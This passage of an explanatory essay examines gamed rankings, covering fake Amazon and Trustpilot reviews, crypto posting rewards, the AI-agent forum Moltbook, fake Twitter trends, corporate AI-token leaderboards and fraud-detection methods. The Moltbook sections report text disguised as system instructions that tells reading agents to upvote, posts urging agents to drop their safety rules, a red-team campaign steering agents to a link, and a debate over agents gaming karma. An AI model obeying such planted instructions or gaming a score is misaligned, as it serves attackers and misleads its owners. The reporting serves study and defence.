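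Sellers also cut prices and bought advertising during their campaigns, so these figures don't show how much the reviews achieved. An accident of timing helps with that. In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted reviews in unusually large numbers. The researchers treated 74 products whose sellers had begun recruiting around then as a comparison group, because those sellers had tried to buy reviews and got little for it. The other products ended up with about 10% more reviews than this group, and their sales-rank number, where lower is better, was about 31% lower. (The researchers put the gap at 45.5%, which is how much higher the unlucky products' number was.)

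Seventy-four products is a small group, and the purge came as the pandemic was changing what people bought. But when the researchers repeated the comparison with invented purge dates four weeks earlier and four weeks later, the difference disappeared. This is good evidence that fake reviews sell products, though the size of the effect is less certain.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products. The deletions seem well aimed, since the deleted reviews were mostly five-star and had more photos than the rest. They were also slow. Deleted reviews had stayed up for a mean of more than 100 days and a median of 53, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. The "verified purchase" label didn't help identify the deleted reviews, because 98% of them had it.

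### Do bought reviews mark bad products?

Few people will buy a new product until someone has reviewed it, even if it is good. A few fake reviews might get a good product past that stage and leave shoppers better off. In a 2006 model by the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas, better sellers buy more fake reviews if demand rises faster and faster as the rating goes up, which is plausible when high ratings also improve a product's place in search results. In a model Mayzlin published the same year, worse sellers spend more on fake reviews.

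The main evidence for the more favorable view comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site where sellers could reward buyers for leaving a review. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) cites a study that found better sellers were more likely to take part, and that the market worked better as a result. But rewarded reviews of this kind don't have to be positive, so a seller with a bad product has little reason to pay for them. The Facebook sellers, by contrast, paid only for five-star reviews.

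Most of the evidence from Amazon suggests that fake reviews did not mainly help good new products. Few of the 1,500 products were new. Their median age was five months, and only 17 began recruiting reviewers in their first week on sale. The share of one-star reviews rose considerably after recruiting stopped, and it rose most for the youngest products. Among products less than 60 days old when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Some of those buyers may have been reacting to the inflated rating rather than to a terrible product, but the rating had misled them in either case.

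Gandhi and colleagues removed the reviews they judged fake from the same products, then estimated the chance that an honest reviewer would give five stars. It was 0.41 for products that bought reviews and 0.64 for those that did not. They labelled a reviewer fake if that reviewer had given five stars to several of the products known to buy reviews. If this wrongly removed some honest praise, the true gap is smaller. Still, the gap and the later one-star reviews both suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews on Amazon mostly sell worse products, which is the more damaging of the two possibilities for a ranking.

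Estimates of how much shoppers lose to fake reviews vary widely. Gandhi and colleagues put the net loss at about 24 cents, or 1% of the median product's price. In their model, fake reviews push shoppers towards worse products, but honest sellers cut their prices to compete, which offsets some of the loss. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, an experiment by Akesson and colleagues, had 10,000 people in the UK choose among five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. One product was worse than the others and one was better. The loss was 12 cents for every dollar spent. Part of the difference arises because prices in the experiment were fixed, so sellers could not cut them to compete.

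Fake reviews also hurt honest sellers. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports from a later version of the same research that sellers who bought reviews sold 27.2% more units and honest sellers 4.4% fewer. Shoppers were bad at telling which products had fakes, and reading the reviews did not improve their guesses. They distrusted very high ratings and paid little attention to the number of reviews, though a large number is one of the better signs of an honest rating. This makes sense because an average built on thousands of reviews is expensive to change.

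### What language models changed

Language models made the text of a review almost free. This hardly mattered to the Facebook sellers, because the text had already been the cheapest part of a $19 fake review. It matters more on sites where anyone can post a review without buying anything.

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) looks for AI's effect on Trustpilot, a site where people review businesses, using 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024. About 40% of them were unverified. For each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices, the study compares the week before with the week after. Its comparison group is verified reviews, which Trustpilot ties to a confirmed transaction.

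After these events, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified reviews. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46. New models, not price cuts, accounted for the change. That isn't surprising, since generating a typical 33-word review already cost about a hundredth of a cent at early-2023 prices.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack their competitors. This is plausible because one fake complaint lowers a well-rated competitor's average as much as several fake compliments raise a firm's own. They also acknowledge that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake reviews that firms write to praise themselves. But honest customers could produce the same pattern. Unverified reviewers were already about a full star harsher than verified ones, and a better chatbot makes it easier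 for an angry customer to write a complaint. The effect is also small. If it applied evenly to every unverified review in the ten weeks after these events, it would amount to around 1,900 extra one-star reviews.

Any count of AI-written reviews is an ambiguous measure of fake ones, because a text detector addresses only whether a person wrote the text, not whether the reviewer used the product. It could flag a customer's honest review of a meal because a chatbot tidied up the wording, and miss a fake review that a Facebook recruit typed by hand without opening the box.

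In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Spero (2025) ran 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products through an AI-text detector. It flagged 909, and 74% of those gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human-written ones. Pangram, which sells the detector, published the post on its website. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written reviews, about a third of the 909 are mistakes. Spero treats it as alarming that 93% of the flagged reviews were verified purchases. We would expect that if most came from ordinary customers, but also if sellers had refunded the reviewers' purchases, so the figure doesn't distinguish genuine reviews from paid ones.

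According to the marketing firm Thrive Agency, Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025, when users contributed about 22 million. Yelp requires reviewers to write their own text, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, so this total includes reviews by diners who used a chatbot as well as by people who never ate at the restaurant.

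Readers can't do much better than the detectors. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that people and language models both struggled to tell AI-generated fake reviews from real ones. In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) showed participants reviews with labels, some of them false, saying whether AI had written them. Participants gave lower scores to reviews labeled as AI-written, whoever had written them, and normal scores to AI-written reviews they thought were by a person. The penalty was smaller for text that a person had written and AI had edited, and it largely vanished when the label added that the review came from a verified experience. Readers seem to mind invented experiences much more than machine-written sentences, so platforms have good reason to focus on checking that the experience was real.

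### Platforms and the law

The platforms' totals are large but hard to compare. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports secondhand that in 2024 Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews, Trustpilot about 4.5 million fake reviews, and Google 240 million reviews that broke any of its policies, including those unrelated to fakes. Trustpilot's figure is the most informative because it is also given as a share of all reviews, 7%. Like Apple's count of blocked ratings, these totals don't show how many fakes got through.

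Whether Amazon gains from fake reviews is unclear. In their 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues calculated that Amazon would lose a little revenue by eliminating them, and would lose the most if it did so quietly, because it would give up the inflated sales without earning any extra trust. The 2025 version of *Misinformation and Mistrust* concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Since the result reversed between drafts, the effect is probably small or sensitive to the model's assumptions, and in either case Amazon has no strong financial reason to remove fake reviews quickly.

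In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews since October 2024, with a maximum penalty of almost $52,000 per violation, UCLA Anderson Review reports. The rule is aimed at reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, and a real customer may use a chatbot to write a review. Spero's post overstates the rule by saying that leaving AI-generated reviews is illegal. The FTC brought cases over fake reviews before the rule took effect, including one in February 2019 against a seller of weight-loss supplements that had bought reviews on Amazon.

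The maximum fine is easily large enough on paper to deter sellers. If a $19 fake review brings in five extra sales at $8 each, the seller makes $21, and a 1-in-2,500 chance of the maximum fine would cancel that profit on average. But many sellers are hard to reach. Sherry He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of their products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. An American regulator can't easily collect a fine from a small company in Shenzhen. Amazon can take money from such a company because it handles the seller's payments, but the rule does not make platforms liable for fake reviews that others post.

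British law puts more of the burden on platforms. Since April 2025 it has banned fake reviews outright and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority, which began investigating the trade in 2020, can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. In January 2025 Google gave the regulator a formal undertaking to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught boosting their ratings with fake reviews. Amazon gave one in June 2025, agreeing to penalize sellers who do the same and to act against those who attach a successful product's reviews to a different one.

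These measures will help most if they make platforms delete fake reviews faster. The sellers caught in Amazon's purge of March 2020 had paid for fake reviews, but their sales kept falling after the purge, even though Amazon fined no one. In other months, Amazon usually deleted fake reviews only after the seller had finished the campaign and gained the extra sales.

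## Engagement scores and karma

On a forum, the accounts that compete for points also award them, and voting is free, whereas a fake reviewer on Amazon has to buy something. If one person controls m accounts, and each posts once and upvotes all the others' posts, every post starts with m − 1 votes and the group collects m × (m − 1). Ten accounts produce 90 votes, and a hundred produce 9,900. Honest members do a milder version of this when they trade votes, much as app developers traded reviews. Many engagement scores also count replies, so a bored or angry reply may raise the score as much as an admiring one.

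### Kaito's Yaps

Kaito, a crypto company, tracks which subjects prominent accounts discuss on X. Users earned points called "Yaps" by posting about crypto there, and those who ranked high on Kaito's leaderboards could receive crypto tokens. Kaito said the score depended on how much a user posted, how much engagement the posts drew and from whom, and how an AI model rated the posts' relevance and originality.

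Giving more weight to engagement from established accounts is a good defence against a ring of new accounts, because their engagement with each other counts for little. The AI judge is a weaker defence, because a participant can use a language model to write hundreds of posts a day that another language model will probably score highly for relevance and originality.

Other companies ran similar schemes, known as "information finance" or InfoFi. Members could earn tokens and perks for spreading a project's messages, according to Social Media Today. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed these schemes for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". Replies are an obvious thing to automate because a reply to a popular account can reach that account's audience.

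On January 15, 2026, X banned apps that reward users for posting and cut off their access to its API, which outside software uses to read and write posts. Bier expected X to improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore" (quoted in The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies*, 2026). X didn't have to identify fake replies, because Kaito couldn't count posts, and so couldn't pay for them, without X's data. X continued its own payments to creators.

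Kaito responded by closing Yaps and its paid leaderboards and announcing Kaito Studio, which its founder, Yu Hu, compared to a traditional marketing platform. Hu said that over the previous year the company had tried stricter eligibility rules, higher thresholds, different incentives, and filters based on users' social and blockchain activity, but that low-quality posts and spam had "largely remained" across the crypto world. He partly blamed changes to X's algorithm and rival schemes with looser thresholds or none. The point about rivals is fair, because Kaito's filters couldn't stop people from posting for another company's tokens. His admission is still notable because he had good reason to claim that the filters had worked.

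Kaito's token fell more than 10% immediately after Bier's announcement and was down 14.5%, at about $0.59, when The Block published its report. That price valued the full supply at $586 million, compared with a peak of nearly $2 billion in February 2025. The token had therefore lost about two-thirds of its value before X acted.

### The 7.75 million posts

On January 10, a few days before the ban, Ki Young Ju, founder of the crypto data firm CryptoQuant, wrote that bots had generated 7,754,367 crypto posts on X the previous day, up 1,224%. Live Bitcoin News reproduces his post, and MEXC's *CryptoQuant CEO Slams X Platform Over Bot Spam Crisis* (2026) attributes the count to a CryptoQuant tool called Radar.

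Live Bitcoin News describes the 7.75 million figure as a count of posts containing crypto keywords. The count doesn't show who wrote them. The reported increase implies a starting level of about 586,000 posts. Ordinary conversation rarely grows thirteenfold, so much of the increase was probably automated, but some of the posts must have come from people. The figure also doesn't connect the posts to Kaito or any other paid scheme. Ju complained that X was hiding genuine crypto accounts instead of catching bots.

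Repeating the keyword count after the ban would have tested Bier's prediction. Neither X nor CryptoQuant seems to have published such a comparison. The ban ended Yaps, but its effect on spam is unknown.

### Moltbook's million and a half agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. It works like Reddit, with topic communities, votes and karma. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, the program whose skill registry showed inflated download counts. OpenClaw activates each agent at regular intervals to fetch a list of instructions from Moltbook and follow them.

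An agent could register on Moltbook by sending one request. Its owner then activated it by posting a code on X. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, had his OpenClaw agent register 500,000 accounts in a single run, according to The AI Times. Moltbook had also left its database publicly accessible. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner.

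That average may not reflect a typical owner. If Nagli's 500,000 accounts were among the 1.5 million, one person was responsible for a third of them, and everyone else averaged 59. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 184,909 agents, about 12% of the registered total, had posted or commented by October 6, 2026.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) concludes that Moltbook had no bot farms, because all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled a single agent. But Moltbook's rules promote one agent per X account, so a person who wants ten agents has a good reason to open ten X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers. Such accounts could belong to people who joined X just to activate an agent, or to a much smaller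 number of people with many throwaway accounts.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) looked for coordination among 27,269 agents and found that 13.7% had similar names, were active at the same times or posted duplicate text. The largest operation posted an identical message for creating crypto tokens 2,411 times under 136 names, which is hard to explain innocently. Activity at the same times is much weaker evidence, because unrelated agents on the same schedule would also be active together.

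### One vote counted many times

Moltbook was meant to count one upvote per agent on each post, and a second upvote cancelled the first. Its voting system had a flaw that programmers call a race condition:

1. A vote arrives, and the server checks whether this agent has already voted.
2. If it has not, the server records the vote and adds one to the score.
3. If 50 votes from the same agent arrive at almost the same moment, many can pass the check before the server has recorded the first.

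"The Scoreboard is Fake", a Moltbook post by an agent named CircuitDreamer, explained how to inflate scores and included working code that sent 50 votes at once. Nobody needed 500,000 accounts to get a huge score this way.

The flaw probably explains the top scores in the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used. A post called "NUCLEAR WAR" had 730,718 points and another had 730,708. To earn that many points honestly, a post would have needed votes from nearly half of all registered agents, most of which never posted or commented. Two such posts would also be unlikely to finish only ten points apart.

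Zhang and colleagues assume that such scores come from agents reacting to the posts, though they don't read the scores as a sign of genuine agreement. They report that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk other agents out of their safety rules, averaged 309 points while normal posts averaged 51, and conclude that the platform rewards attacks. Their own numbers make this doubtful. They identified 15,915 attacks in posts and comments combined. Even if all of these were posts, their scores would total 4.9 million points, and the four highest-scoring posts account for 2.8 million of that. Without those four, the average would be at most 135. If only 10,000 of the attacks were posts, it would be about 33, less than for normal posts.

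In the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to March 9, the highest score on any post was 7,858, so Moltbook had presumably deleted or corrected the inflated scores by then.

### The post that predicted its own success

In early February, a post by an agent called SelfOrigin reached the top of Moltbook's ranking. In it, SelfOrigin predicted that the post would get a lot of upvotes and become number one, then apologised for tricking the agents who voted for it. The post had 26,729 upvotes, 124 downvotes and 1,955 comments. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth attribute its success to the agents' responsiveness to confident claims, which meant that predicting the post's rise could bring it about.

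Several things count against this story. The post had about 14 upvotes for every comment, while busy posts on Moltbook usually had far more comments than upvotes. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) grouped 4,943 posts with more than 50 comments by subject, and those in the largest group, about agents' memory, averaged 780 comments and 27 upvotes. Choosing posts by their comments exaggerates the contrast, but not nearly enough to account for it. The AI Times also names SelfOrigin among the people who had demonstrated the voting flaw. Most likely, SelfOrigin multiplied the votes and the text was a joke about it, although some agents may well have voted because the post told them to.

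Others tried to get votes from agents by instructing them directly. On January 31, two accounts that 10a Labs believes had a single operator published 5,295 posts offering "Karma for Karma", 4,999 of them within one minute. Another 1,884 posts from the same accounts contained text disguised as system instructions, which told any agent reading it to upvote and follow. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed.

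### A test of coordinated posting

The research group Zenity Labs ran a campaign to test whether posts could make agents follow a harmless link. Its report, *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, describes how hard it was to get posts seen. Some posts had held the top of the "Hot" list for more than 17 days, and the group estimated that a new post needed about 1,100 upvotes in less than a minute to enter the top ten. In the list of new posts, crypto spam buried everything within minutes.

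The researchers first tested their wording in private. They inserted a post of their own into saved copies of Moltbook's feed and showed the result to agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models. The agents mostly ignored crude instructions, and they skipped or downvoted posts that pushed too hard for engagement, which is another reason to doubt the usual account of SelfOrigin. Posts that told a story and ended with an open question did better.

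Moltbook limited each account to one post every two hours on its first day and one every half hour after that. It also suspended accounts that repeated themselves. The researchers opened more accounts, generated a different version of the post each time and had their accounts upvote one another. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers' own accounts, and 19 comments from other accounts. Within a week, agents at more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries had followed the link.

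The campaign clearly influenced agents, but the effect of the coordinated votes is unclear because the researchers did not run matching posts without them. Their first handwritten post got five upvotes with no help and a modified version got none, so luck and timing mattered a good deal. Thirty-five upvotes were also far too few to get the post onto the "Hot" list. A few spare accounts could give a post a respectable score for the minutes it was visible, but reaching the top of the rankings required either a large number of accounts or exploiting the voting flaw.

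### Karma and activity

Karma is supposed to reward agents for contributions that others value. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared karma with agents' activity, using 1.3 million posts, 6.7 million comments and 108,490 profiles. The correlation between an agent's karma and its total number of posts and comments was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points and four posts. The top five agents had 551,000 points between them, about 18% of all the karma on the site.

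Ordinary votes on the surviving posts can't account for this. Even if each of the leading agent's four posts had matched the highest score in the dataset, together they would have brought in only about 31,000 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts received their karma from outside. Karma left over from the voting flaw seems at least as likely an explanation. At the end of January, the exposed database listed an agent called KingMolt with 502,223 karma and 18 followers. That is more than twice the highest figure in the later dataset, so Moltbook had apparently removed some but not all of the inflated karma before that dataset was collected.

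The correlation would be low even if karma worked fairly well for the other agents, because a few enormous values can outweigh the rest. Karma gave little basis for comparing ordinary agents, since the median agent had one point. Downvotes were only 0.6% of upvotes, so agents hardly ever lost karma for bad posts.

Karma may have affected who got attention. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 points drew comments 96% of the time, compared with 40% for all posts. Longer posts also drew more comments, but upvotes had almost no relation to a post's length or to whether it contained a link. Length and links are poor measures of quality, so this result is weak support for Zerhoudi and colleagues' interpretation that votes carry no information about quality. A fair test would need people to rate the posts.

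The relationship between comments and upvotes on Moltbook remained unusual long after the chaotic first weeks. De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes rise with the number of comments to the power of 0.79. A discussion with ten times as many comments therefore has about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

One possible reason is that Moltbook's instructions to agents long included commenting as a regular step, but not upvoting. Around March 1, a new version added an instruction to upvote whatever they enjoyed. The share of comments with upvotes then rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly, so missing instructions can't be the whole explanation. Another possible reason, suggested by Zenity Labs, is that agents kept returning to the same posts, where a new comment added to the total but a repeated upvote cancelled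 the earlier one. De Marzo and colleagues rule out several explanations, including more downvotes in long discussions, but do not identify the cause.

### Did the agents want karma?

Spinner and Illingworth write that the agents competed for upvotes without anyone telling them to. If so, Moltbook would be an early example of AI agents gaming a metric on their own initiative, but the evidence is thin. Moltbook's instructions urged agents to take part because "communities need participation to thrive". The March version told them not to post merely because some time had passed, and posts per day then fell by 48%. The drop suggests that many agents had been posting because a checklist told them to, although Moltbook changed other instructions at the same time, and Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change.

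Some of the busiest operations were trying to make money. In Moltbook's largest community, 64% of posts were automated messages for creating crypto tokens. The operators of those accounts had chosen that goal before the agents saw any karma scores.

An agent's owner can dictate a post word for word, and on Moltbook it looks the same as one the agent composed itself. Moltbook introduced a CAPTCHA in February, but 10a Labs notes that people could solve it by hand or with a language model. Tenable, a security company, found no easy way to tell apart agents, spam bots and people pretending to be bots.

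Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tries to use timing to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that people prompted. Li reasons that an agent left to itself posts at the regular intervals of its wake-up schedule, and that a person's prompts disturb this rhythm. Li concludes that people were behind most of the famous posts about consciousness, religion and hostility to humanity. However, the method has trouble with ordinary scripts. Of the 100 most active agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 99 had irregular rhythms, but they posted in bursts, often with less than a second between actions, which is too fast for a person to have been typing. An irregular rhythm can therefore come from a person's prompts or from a script running unattended.

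Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during American and European business hours, which they take as a sign that people were directing most agents. The pattern could also mean that agents stop when their owners turn off their laptops. Timing can support estimates for the whole population, but it can't show whether a person or an agent decided to write a particular post. Outsiders can't determine this for SelfOrigin's post or for most others.

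### Fake trends in Turkey

Years before Moltbook, operators in Turkey found an easy way to get a phrase onto Twitter's list of trending topics. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas et al., 2021) describes the method. Software made many accounts tweet the phrase at once, surrounded by random words, and then deleted the tweets almost immediately. Twitter's ranking did not account for deletions, so the phrase could stay on the list after the tweets were gone, and real users who saw it began to discuss it.

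Many of the accounts belonged to real people whose logins the operators had stolen. Deleting the tweets quickly helped hide them from these owners and their followers. Elmas and colleagues found more than 19,000 fake trends and 108,000 accounts that had taken part. Like Moltbook's server, Twitter's trend counter added signals promptly but failed to remove them. Twitter could have stopped this version of the attack by recounting the surviving tweets before it showed a trend, though operators could then have left their tweets up longer.

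### Company leaderboards of AI use

In 2026, employees at some technology companies began competing over how much AI they used. The usual measure is the token, the unit of text a language model reads and writes, which is about four characters long. A Meta employee built an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". The news site The Information first reported the leaderboard, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes its report at length.

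Meta employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user's figure was 281 billion, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. If that is the total for the 30 days, it averages about 108,000 tokens a second, roughly the length of a short novel. Much of this use could be legitimate, because an agent may reread the same files at every step of a task, and each reading adds to the count. But some employees left agents running for hours just to raise their numbers.

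These employees did not need fake accounts or fake signals. AI models really did process every token, so no filter could have found anything to subtract. Meta paid for the tokens, so gaming the leaderboard cost the employees almost nothing. Because every signal also counted, even a silly title was enough of a reward to meet the earlier condition for when gaming is worthwhile.

Fortune (2026) reported the leaderboard's end on April 9, three days after The Information's story about it. Its creator had set it up independently. Neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had made the top 250.

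A similar habit at Amazon did not depend on titles. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon told employees that their token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Amazon would have had to convince employees that nobody was looking at the number, which is difficult to do while still collecting it.

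## Detecting gamed signals and how gamers adapt

Unlike Meta's token leaderboard, most gamed rankings contain fake signals. A platform can look for them by examining the items that received signals, the accounts that sent them, and groups of accounts that repeatedly send signals to the same items.

### Items and accounts

The simplest method is to check individual items. A music service counts the plays of each song and investigates any song that has far more than its artist's following would explain. This misses anyone who spreads plays thinly over a large catalogue, as Michael Smith did. Even when it detects fake plays, it doesn't show who sent them.

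A platform can learn more from accounts, because it can see when an account is active, what device it uses and who pays for it. Martens and Maalej's study of fake app reviews also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, on 8,000 fake and 8,000 ordinary reviews from Apple's App Store. The classifier used 15 numbers describing the app, the reviewer and the review's length. They left out the wording, partly because an earlier classifier that relied on the text of Yelp reviews was right only 67.8% of the time. The best version of theirs was right 97% of the time. It relied almost entirely on how many reviews the app had, how many the reviewer had written, and how often the reviewer wrote them.

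The 97% is probably too high. Only 721 reviewers wrote the fake reviews, about 12 each, so most of the fakes in each test came from people whose other reviews the classifier was trained on. Account checks are also less effective when the account is real, as with stolen accounts and people paid to install apps on their own phones.

### How CopyCatch finds a group

A Facebook account can like a Page only once, so a seller who promises 1,000 Likes needs 1,000 accounts. Accounts are hard to get, so the seller reuses them for the next customer. After a few orders, the same accounts have liked the same Pages at about the same times.

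Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, describe how Facebook searched for this pattern. A group is suspicious if at least n accounts all liked the same m Pages, and liked each Page within a short window. The windows for different Pages can be months apart. The search works like this:

1. Pick one Like at random and note its Page and time.
2. Find the accounts that liked that Page at around that time. Most may be innocent.
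3. Look for other Pages that many of these accounts also liked close together, and add them until there are m Pages.
4. Shift each Page's window to take in as many of the accounts as possible, and swap a Page for another if the new one covers the same accounts and more.
5. Repeat step 4 until nothing changes, then check whether at least n accounts remain.

Facebook ran many of these searches at once from different starting points. An account had to match on only a set proportion of the Pages, so it could skip one or two and still be caught.

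Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with limits of 20 accounts, 5 Pages and one week. Suppose a seller has 1,000 accounts and 100 customers. Without the limits, the accounts could deliver 100,000 Likes in a day. Under the limits, if the seller fills each order as fully as possible, the first four Pages can get 1,000 Likes each, but the other 96 can get only 19 each. The total is 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 Likes, after which each Page can gain about 19 a week.

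A seller could do better by planning which accounts serve which customers. Finding the best plan is a version of a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, and it had no general solution when Facebook built CopyCatch. A simpler option is to use each account for fewer customers, but that raises the cost of each Like. If an account costs $1 (an invented figure), it adds 2 cents to the price of a Like when it serves 50 customers and 25 cents when it serves four.

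Facebook staff investigated 22 of the groups that CopyCatch found in February 2013, and all 22 had obtained their Likes deceptively. Five consisted of fake accounts. The other 17 used real people's accounts, mostly through malicious browser extensions, so they would have passed a check that each account belonged to a real person. The number of users caught also fell over three months. Beutel and colleagues interpret this as a decline in fake Likes, but the number would also have fallen if sellers had learned to stay under CopyCatch's limits.

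### Camouflage

Sellers often have their accounts follow famous singers or review popular products so that each account looks normal. In *FRAUDAR*, Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) designed a method that this doesn't fool. It scores a set of accounts and items by dividing the number of connections inside the set by the number of members. The program starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the least suspicious member until none remain. It then returns the highest-scoring set it found along the way, and Hooi and colleagues prove that this set's score is at least half the highest possible.

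Connections to popular items count for less, because a famous singer has many genuine followers. This discount depends on the item's popularity, not on how many connections the account has. So when a fake account follows 500 singers, it adds connections outside the suspicious set but doesn't change the weight of those inside it.

Hooi and colleagues ran the program on a 2009 copy of Twitter's network with 1.47 billion follows and found a group of 4,031 accounts following 4,313 others, with 68% of the possible connections between the two sets. They checked a sample by hand without knowing which accounts the program had picked. Of the followers, 57% looked fraudulent or had been deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of accounts with similar follower counts and 12% of accounts chosen at random. The group as a whole was plainly suspicious, but the check found nothing against 43% of the followers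 individually.

Honest groups can also be dense, and fraud that is much sparser than the densest honest group will probably escape detection. On a music service, thousands of fans play the same dozen songs on the day an album comes out. The service has to tolerate at least that much coordination, which lets bots do the same.

Gamers have found other ways to look less like a group. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that used 3 million accounts to follow only 20 targets. Each account had at most 20 connections inside the group, compared with about 1,400 per member in the Twitter group, so the Weibo group would score low on a measure based on connections per member. CopyCatch's pattern of a few targets and many accounts fits the Weibo case better, unless the accounts act at different times. But spreading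 the activity over time slows delivery, which doesn't work for customers who want to enter this week's chart.

Platforms also need to act quickly. *Dupin* (2025), developed with the delivery and payments company Grab, searches for dense groups in networks with billions of connections, where businesses need results within seconds. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) tries to identify the people behind the accounts. It links the accounts that reviewed an app on Google Play by their shared activity, then cuts the network at its weakest points until each remaining piece probably belongs to one paid worker. A platform that identifies a worker can close all of that worker's accounts together.

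Language models help gamers most in evading checks that examine one account at a time. A model can give each of 1,000 accounts its own writing style, interests and inactive hours, and on Moltbook even detailed timing data was not enough to tell whether a person or an agent was behind a post. But all 1,000 accounts still have to vote for the same post, so a check that compares accounts can look for that coordination. Google's 2026 system for removing channels of synthetic video looks for coordinated accounts for much the same reason.

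### When most accounts are honest

A detector with a low error rate can still wrongly flag many people. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 2% of them automated, and its detector catches 95% of the automated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1.9 million automated accounts and 980,000 legitimate ones.

1. There are 2 million automated accounts, and the detector flags 1.9 million of them.
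2. There are 98 million real people, and it flags 980,000 of them.
3. It flags 2.88 million accounts in total, of which 34% belong to real people.

If the platform bans everyone the detector flags, a third of the bans are mistakes. The share depends on how common the automated accounts are as well as on the error rate. With the same 95% catch rate:

| Automated share of all accounts | Real people wrongly flagged | Real people among those flagged |
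|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 34% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A platform can require a second, independent sign of automation before it acts. If the second test has the same error rates as the first, 9,800 real people fail both, while the platform still catches 1.8 million automated accounts. In practice, though, the errors are seldom independent. For example, someone travelling abroad with a borrowed phone looks unusual in both location and device.

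When tested on equal numbers of fake and ordinary reviews, Martens and Maalej's classifier found 96% of the fakes, and 97% of the reviews it flagged were fake. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.6% of ordinary reviews. At that rate, if only 1% of all reviews were fake, nearly three-quarters of the reviews it flagged would be ordinary. When they retrained it on data with 1% fakes, 90% of the reviews it flagged were fake, but it found only 76% of the fakes. When fakes are rare, a platform has to accept either more false accusations or more missed fakes.

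### Synthetic music is a different question

Deezer's detector for AI-generated music has much better figures. Deezer (2026) estimates that it misses 2 in 1,000 synthetic tracks, and Deezer's *Detect AI music* puts its rate of wrong flags below 0.01%. On peak days, the service receives nearly 90,000 synthetic tracks and about as many others (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). The detector would therefore wrongly flag fewer than nine tracks a day, or at most about 3,300 a year. This case matches the bottom row of the table, where the error rate is low and half the tracks are synthetic.

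Three Deezer researchers, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), found in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* that it was surprisingly easy to build a detector with 99.8% accuracy, but warned that such detectors may fail on altered audio or music from unfamiliar generators. In an outside study, *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on a collection of 361,166 tracks. Deezer's published method scored 97.6%, averaged over its success rates on human and synthetic music. If its errors were equally common on both, it would wrongly flag about 2,200 of 90,000 human tracks a day. The study did not directly test the system Deezer runs, and its standard test used only ten-second excerpts, but the result is a reason not to rely on the 0.01% figure for music from other sources.

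A streaming service needs one test for how a song was made and another for who is playing it. Only the second shows fraud, because even a perfect detector of synthetic music would not detect fake listeners. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. These were real subscribers, though many may not have known they had such tracks. Bots can also play human recordings, as Smith's did at first.

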